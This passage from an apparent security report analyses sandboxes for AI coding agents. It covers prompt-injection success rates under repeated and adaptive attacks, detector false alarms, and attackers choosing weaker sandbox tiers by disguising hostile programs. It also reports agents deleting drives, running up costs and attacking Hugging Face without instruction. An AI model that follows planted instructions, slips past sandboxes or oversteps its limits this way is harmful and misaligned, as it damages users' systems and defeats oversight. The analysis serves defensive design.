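Simple checks are still worth repeating after every update. A test that tried to read a forbidden file would have alerted a developer to PandasAI 3.0's weaker defaults before users arrived.

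### Nine controls and four threats

NVIDIA lists three controls as required and six as recommended. It designed the list mainly to counter indirect prompt injection and leaves users to deal with inaccurate output, so the ratings for the other threats are inferences from how each control works.

| Control | Accidental bug | Indirect prompt injection | Hostile user | Supply-chain attack | What it leaves open |
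|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required:** limit outgoing connections | Some help | Strong | Some help | Strong | Theft through an approved service, or output shown to a hostile user |
| **Required:** block writes outside the project | Strong | Strong | Some help | Strong | Damage inside the project |
| **Required:** block changes to configuration files | Some help | Strong | Little help | Some help | Hostile settings already in a cloned project |
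| Block reads outside the project | Little help | Strong | Strong | Strong | Keys stored in the project |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | Some help | Strong | Little help | Strong | Files and keys inside the sandbox |
| Use a separate kernel | Little help | Some help | Strong | Some help | Flaws in the virtual machine software, and misuse of permitted access |
| Ask again for every exception | Some help | Some help | None | Some help | Careless approval |
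| Supply only the keys a task needs | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Misuse of those keys during the task |
| Discard or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Some help | Some help | Strong | Some help | Theft before the reset, and changes saved to the project |

The ratings assume that the control covers the relevant code. For example, blocking writes does not protect against a malicious package that the developer installs outside the sandbox.

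Giving an agent fewer keys helps against all four threats, as the PocketOS deletion suggested, but NVIDIA recommends this rather than requiring it. NVIDIA presumably reasons that blocking connections and writes prevents the simplest attacks even when the agent has keys. For an agent that manages cloud services, limiting keys should probably take priority over blocking connections and writes, because the agent needs its connection to those services and can do the most damage through it.

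NVIDIA's advice on approvals is stricter than most products' defaults. It says the agent should ask each time it wants an exception, because if approval for one legitimate edit to a startup file carried over, an attacker could use it to change the file later. It also says some files should stay off limits even if the user approves the change. To keep requests rare, NVIDIA suggests allowing routine work inside the project without approval and setting narrow exceptions in advance.

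SideKernel meets some of NVIDIA's required controls. It blocks writes outside the project, but it can limit connections only by cutting off nearly all of them. It does not protect configuration files in the project, because the agent can edit the whole shared folder. A hook planted there could run on the Mac if the developer later opens the project outside the sandbox. SideKernel therefore lacks a control that NVIDIA considers essential, even though it treats the agent as an adversary and provides a separate kernel, which NVIDIA only recommends.

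Sandlock can meet all three requirements for the commands it runs. Its policies can list approved destinations, writable folders and forbidden paths, and a developer could put the project's configuration files on the forbidden list. She has to write that policy correctly and make sure the agent's own editing tool follows it too.

For a developer working on her own projects, Sandlock's finer control over files and connections is probably worth more than SideKernel's separate kernel, but the separate kernel matters more for running code from strangers. Sandlock could also run inside SideKernel's Linux virtual machine if the kernel there is version 6.12 or later.

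## Why mostly benign use does not justify a weaker sandbox

Most people who ask an agent to write and run code want a chart, a bug fix or a working website. Strong isolation slows all of them down to stop a few attackers. If only one program in 100,000 is hostile, a designer may well ask why everyone else should accept the delay.

### Fifty breaches and one-hundredth of an accident

Suppose a service runs 10 million programs a day in a sandbox with one hole, so obscure that only one ordinary program in a billion would hit it by chance. The service would have an accident once every 100 days on average. An engineer who tested the sandbox with a million ordinary programs would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

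Suppose one run in 100,000 is hostile. That makes 100 hostile runs a day, and if half of them succeed, the service has 50 breaches a day. Attacks then cause 5,000 times as many incidents as accidents do, although 99.999 percent of runs are benign.

A buggy program hits a hole in the sandbox only by chance, but an attacker looks for the hole and writes a program to exploit it. If the service made the hole ten times harder to hit by chance, accidents would fall from one every 100 days to one every 1,000. An attacker who still knew how to reach the hole would succeed as often as before.

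The assumption that half the attacks succeed is high, since attackers may take months to find the hole, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If only one hostile run in 100 succeeded, there would still be one breach a day, 100 times the accident rate. If half succeeded, successful attacks would be as rare as accidents only if one run in 500 million were hostile. A service open to the public can't know that so few of its runs are hostile.

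Counting breaches can also mislead, because stealing the same database password 50 times does little more harm than stealing it once. At 50 breaches a day, the first theft would happen after about half an hour.

### Why detection does not rescue the design

The service could keep its weak sandbox and try to detect hostile programs. Suppose its detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the service needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days. These reviewers would probably start approving nearly every program, like the Claude Code users who approve nearly every permission prompt.

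Blocking every flagged program automatically would save the labour. It would also block one harmless program in 100, which may be tolerable because an agent can often rewrite the program and continue. But an attacker can also rewrite a blocked program. Even if she doesn't, one hostile run a day gets past the detector, and if half of those succeed, the service has a breach every two days. That is far fewer than 50 a day, but still 50 times the accident rate.

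Tracking failures by account, as Park recommends, makes the alarms more useful. Suppose a million honest users each run ten programs a day. If false alarms occur at random, only about 110 of these users will have three or more that day, few enough for a small team to investigate. In practice, false alarms are less random, since someone who works on network tools may set them off all day. The service also may not find an attacker this way until after her first success.

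The 99 percent figure is also doubtful, because a detector that scores well against known attacks may do worse against an attacker who adapts to it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites older research in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences against indirect prompt injection about half the time, a problem defenders still have.

Some newer detectors do help. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested "probes" that check tool output for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Without probes, 0.56 percent of attacks in a coding test succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With probes, those figures fell to 0.18 percent and 4 of the 40. The results do not include a false-alarm rate, which a service would need before using the probes to block anything.

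Anthropic's strongest result came from a browser test of auto mode, which combines the probes with a second detector that blocks dangerous actions. None of the 1,290 attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent without these safeguards. But a test of this size could still produce no successes if the true success rate were about 0.2 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 independent tries.

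### What repeated attempts achieve

If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attacker with a 1 percent chance per try has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 tries.

Real attacks do not follow this formula. The last column of the table applies it to the published single-try rate so readers can compare the prediction with the result.

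| Model and test | One try | Several tries | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test, November 2025 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
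| Claude Opus 5, coding test, July 2026 | 0.56% (average of all tries) | 33% of scenarios after 200 | 67% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat and the rest from Anthropic. The rows exclude Anthropic's extra safeguards for its own models, though the first may include them, since The Decoder describes the attacks on Opus 4.5 as breaking through its safeguards. Safeguards reduced the 78.6 percent figure for Opus 4.6 to 57.1 percent.

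Repeating an attack helps less than the formula predicts because a model is weak in some situations and strong in others. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, all in the same 13 scenarios. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker outside a test can move to a situation where the model is weak.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers public red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make AI models break their rules. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded. If every message had the same chance, nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once. Yet only 1,179 people did, averaging 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages,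 so the totals cannot separate skill from persistence. They do suggest that a service's operators should worry less about the average attacker than about the best ones.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed much more often than the formula predicts. *IterInject* (2026) describes a program that revises a planted instruction based on how the model responded. It succeeded in 635 of 992 cases on four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), taking about three attempts on average. Only 19 of these successes came from the original wording. That figure is less certain than the total, because one model's reported average of 1.62 attempts is too low if nearly all its successes needed a revision.

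Anthropic considers its own coding test harsh because real attackers usually cannot practise on their target, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. A hostile user, however, can practise on the service. Anthropic also notes that one instruction planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. The attacker therefore gets many tries without targeting any victim twice.

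The test could also have been harder. The automated attacker had trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5, so one trained directly on Opus 5 might have done better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests.

Results depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna, which makes Luna the safest of the three. Luna was the least safe on the Gray Swan test that Anthropic reports, where attackers succeeded within 15 tries 43.9 percent of the time against Luna, 30.4 percent against Terra and 20.0 percent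 against Sol.

Buyers have had few figures on how often repeated attacks succeed. When VentureBeat compared four developers in June 2026, only Anthropic published such figures. Gray Swan's tracker now covers many companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

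All these percentages measure how often a model follows an attacker's instruction in a test. They do not measure the chance of a breach in a real product, which also depends on what the sandbox and the agent's credentials allow. But even the best models follow hostile instructions often enough that a service should expect its agent to follow some.

### Damage without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, makes a good case for worrying more about accidents. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases in which agents caused damage that mattered to businesses. In 188 of these, an agent harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

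Deletion was the most common type of damage, with 65 incidents, most involving coding agents. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive while running unattended for about 40 minutes. The study also found expensive loops, including one in which a coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours because nothing stopped it from retrying.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* rightly argues that standard lists of threats to agents mostly assume an attacker and underrate the damage an agent can do while trying to help. A designer who thought only about attackers might have protected PocketOS against intruders but left its agent able to delete the production database.

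The tally is rough, however. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the reports and reviewed the results by hand. They do not explain why their three main categories add up to 218 incidents instead of 188. They write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had recovered it a month before they published. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agents.

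A more basic limitation is that the researchers looked for damage by agents and set the other reports aside, so their count cannot show whether accidents outnumber attacks. A deleted database is also much easier to notice than a stolen key, and Halamish and Tokarev themselves think companies seldom disclose leaked secrets.

The tally and the worked example are compatible because they concern different kinds of weakness. In the example, one run in 200,000 is a successful attack, so accidents cause more incidents than attackers if more than one ordinary program in 200,000 hits the weakness by chance. Ordinary programs would hit a subtle kernel flaw far less often than that, but they may misuse a token that can delete production data more often. For many companies, restricting that token's permissions is a better first step than buying a stronger sandbox. It doesn't protect against the kernel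 flaw, however, which a service with hostile users still has to contain.

### When a lighter sandbox is enough

Strong isolation has drawbacks, but for a hosted service the extra computing time may cost little. Suppose isolation adds a quarter of a second to each program, about what Docker added to a short command in Sandlock's tests. Ten million programs a day would then use about 700 extra machine-hours. At an illustrative price of ten cents an hour, the service would spend $70 a day, which is trivial compared with the damage from 50 breaches.

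Inconvenience can matter more. Developers have to wait for approvals, do without tools that fail inside the sandbox, and maintain lists of permitted addresses. If this annoys them enough, they may turn the sandbox off, in which case a less restrictive one that they kept on would have protected them better.

The expected daily loss from attacks is the number of daily runs multiplied by the share that are hostile, the chance that a hostile run succeeds, and the loss from each success. A sandbox mainly reduces the chance of success, so a stronger one would prevent little further loss if the hostile share or the loss from each success is close to zero.

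The hostile share is close to zero when no outsider can influence the code, meaning that strangers cannot type requests, the agent reads no outside text, and it installs no unapproved packages. People often think they meet these conditions when they don't. For example, an analyst working alone on her own laptop still lets in outside text if she gives the agent a spreadsheet from a supplier.

The loss is close to zero when the code can reach nothing an attacker wants. This requires a sandbox that holds no secrets or other users' data, limits computing time so that nobody can use it as a free server, and is offline so that nobody can use it to attack other people's systems.

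A student who asks a model to plot her own measurements on an offline computer with no private files meets both conditions. She needs only a time limit, a memory limit and a spare copy of the data. Either condition might be enough alone, but requiring both is safer because people misjudge whether they hold. The first is especially weak for highly capable agents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an outsider telling them to.

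### Risk tiers that an attacker can choose

A service with varied work may want a light, fast sandbox for routine programs and a stronger one for risky programs. Suppose it sends 95 percent of programs to the light sandbox, which has the hole from the worked example. If hostile runs followed the same split, 95 of the 100 would go there. If attackers can choose the sandbox, all 100 will go there, and the service will again have 50 breaches a day, even with the stronger sandbox in place.

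If a service chooses a program's sandbox tier by how dangerous the program looks, it indirectly lets attackers choose the less secure tier. An attacker will make her program look harmless, as Rubrik's researcher did by disguising one as a performance test. A project's own settings file must not decide the tier either, because the attacker may have written it.

The choice of model can work as a tier too. A service might send easy requests to a cheaper model, and on the Gray Swan test attacks succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. An attacker who can plant text in a task that looks easy would then face the weaker model. She may also be able to choose how she reaches the same model. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more than six times as often in Anthropic's browser test as in its coding test, though the tests used different attacks and numbers of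 tries.

A detector is still useful for sorting programs between a stronger and a lighter sandbox, and its mistakes do less harm here than when it blocks programs. The 100,000 harmless programs it wrongly flags each day would run a little more slowly in the stronger sandbox instead of failing. Some hostile programs would still reach the lighter sandbox, so the service cannot keep anything valuable there.

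Sandbox tiers are more secure if the service assigns them by what a program can reach rather than how it looks. A program in the light tier gets the current user's harmless data but no keys, network connection or access to other customers' files. If a job needs a package from the internet or a database password, the service starts it in the stronger tier. An attacker then gains nothing by choosing the light tier.

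This works only if the tiers run on different machines and the stronger tier treats every file from the lighter one as untrusted. Cline's release job failed to do so with its shared cache.

A service can test its sandbox tiers by assuming that every hostile run goes to the lightest one and listing what the attacker could reach from there. If the list contains only the attacker's own data and a few seconds of computing time, the light tier is good enough. If it contains another customer's files, the programs that need those files belong in the stronger tier, even if attacks are rare.
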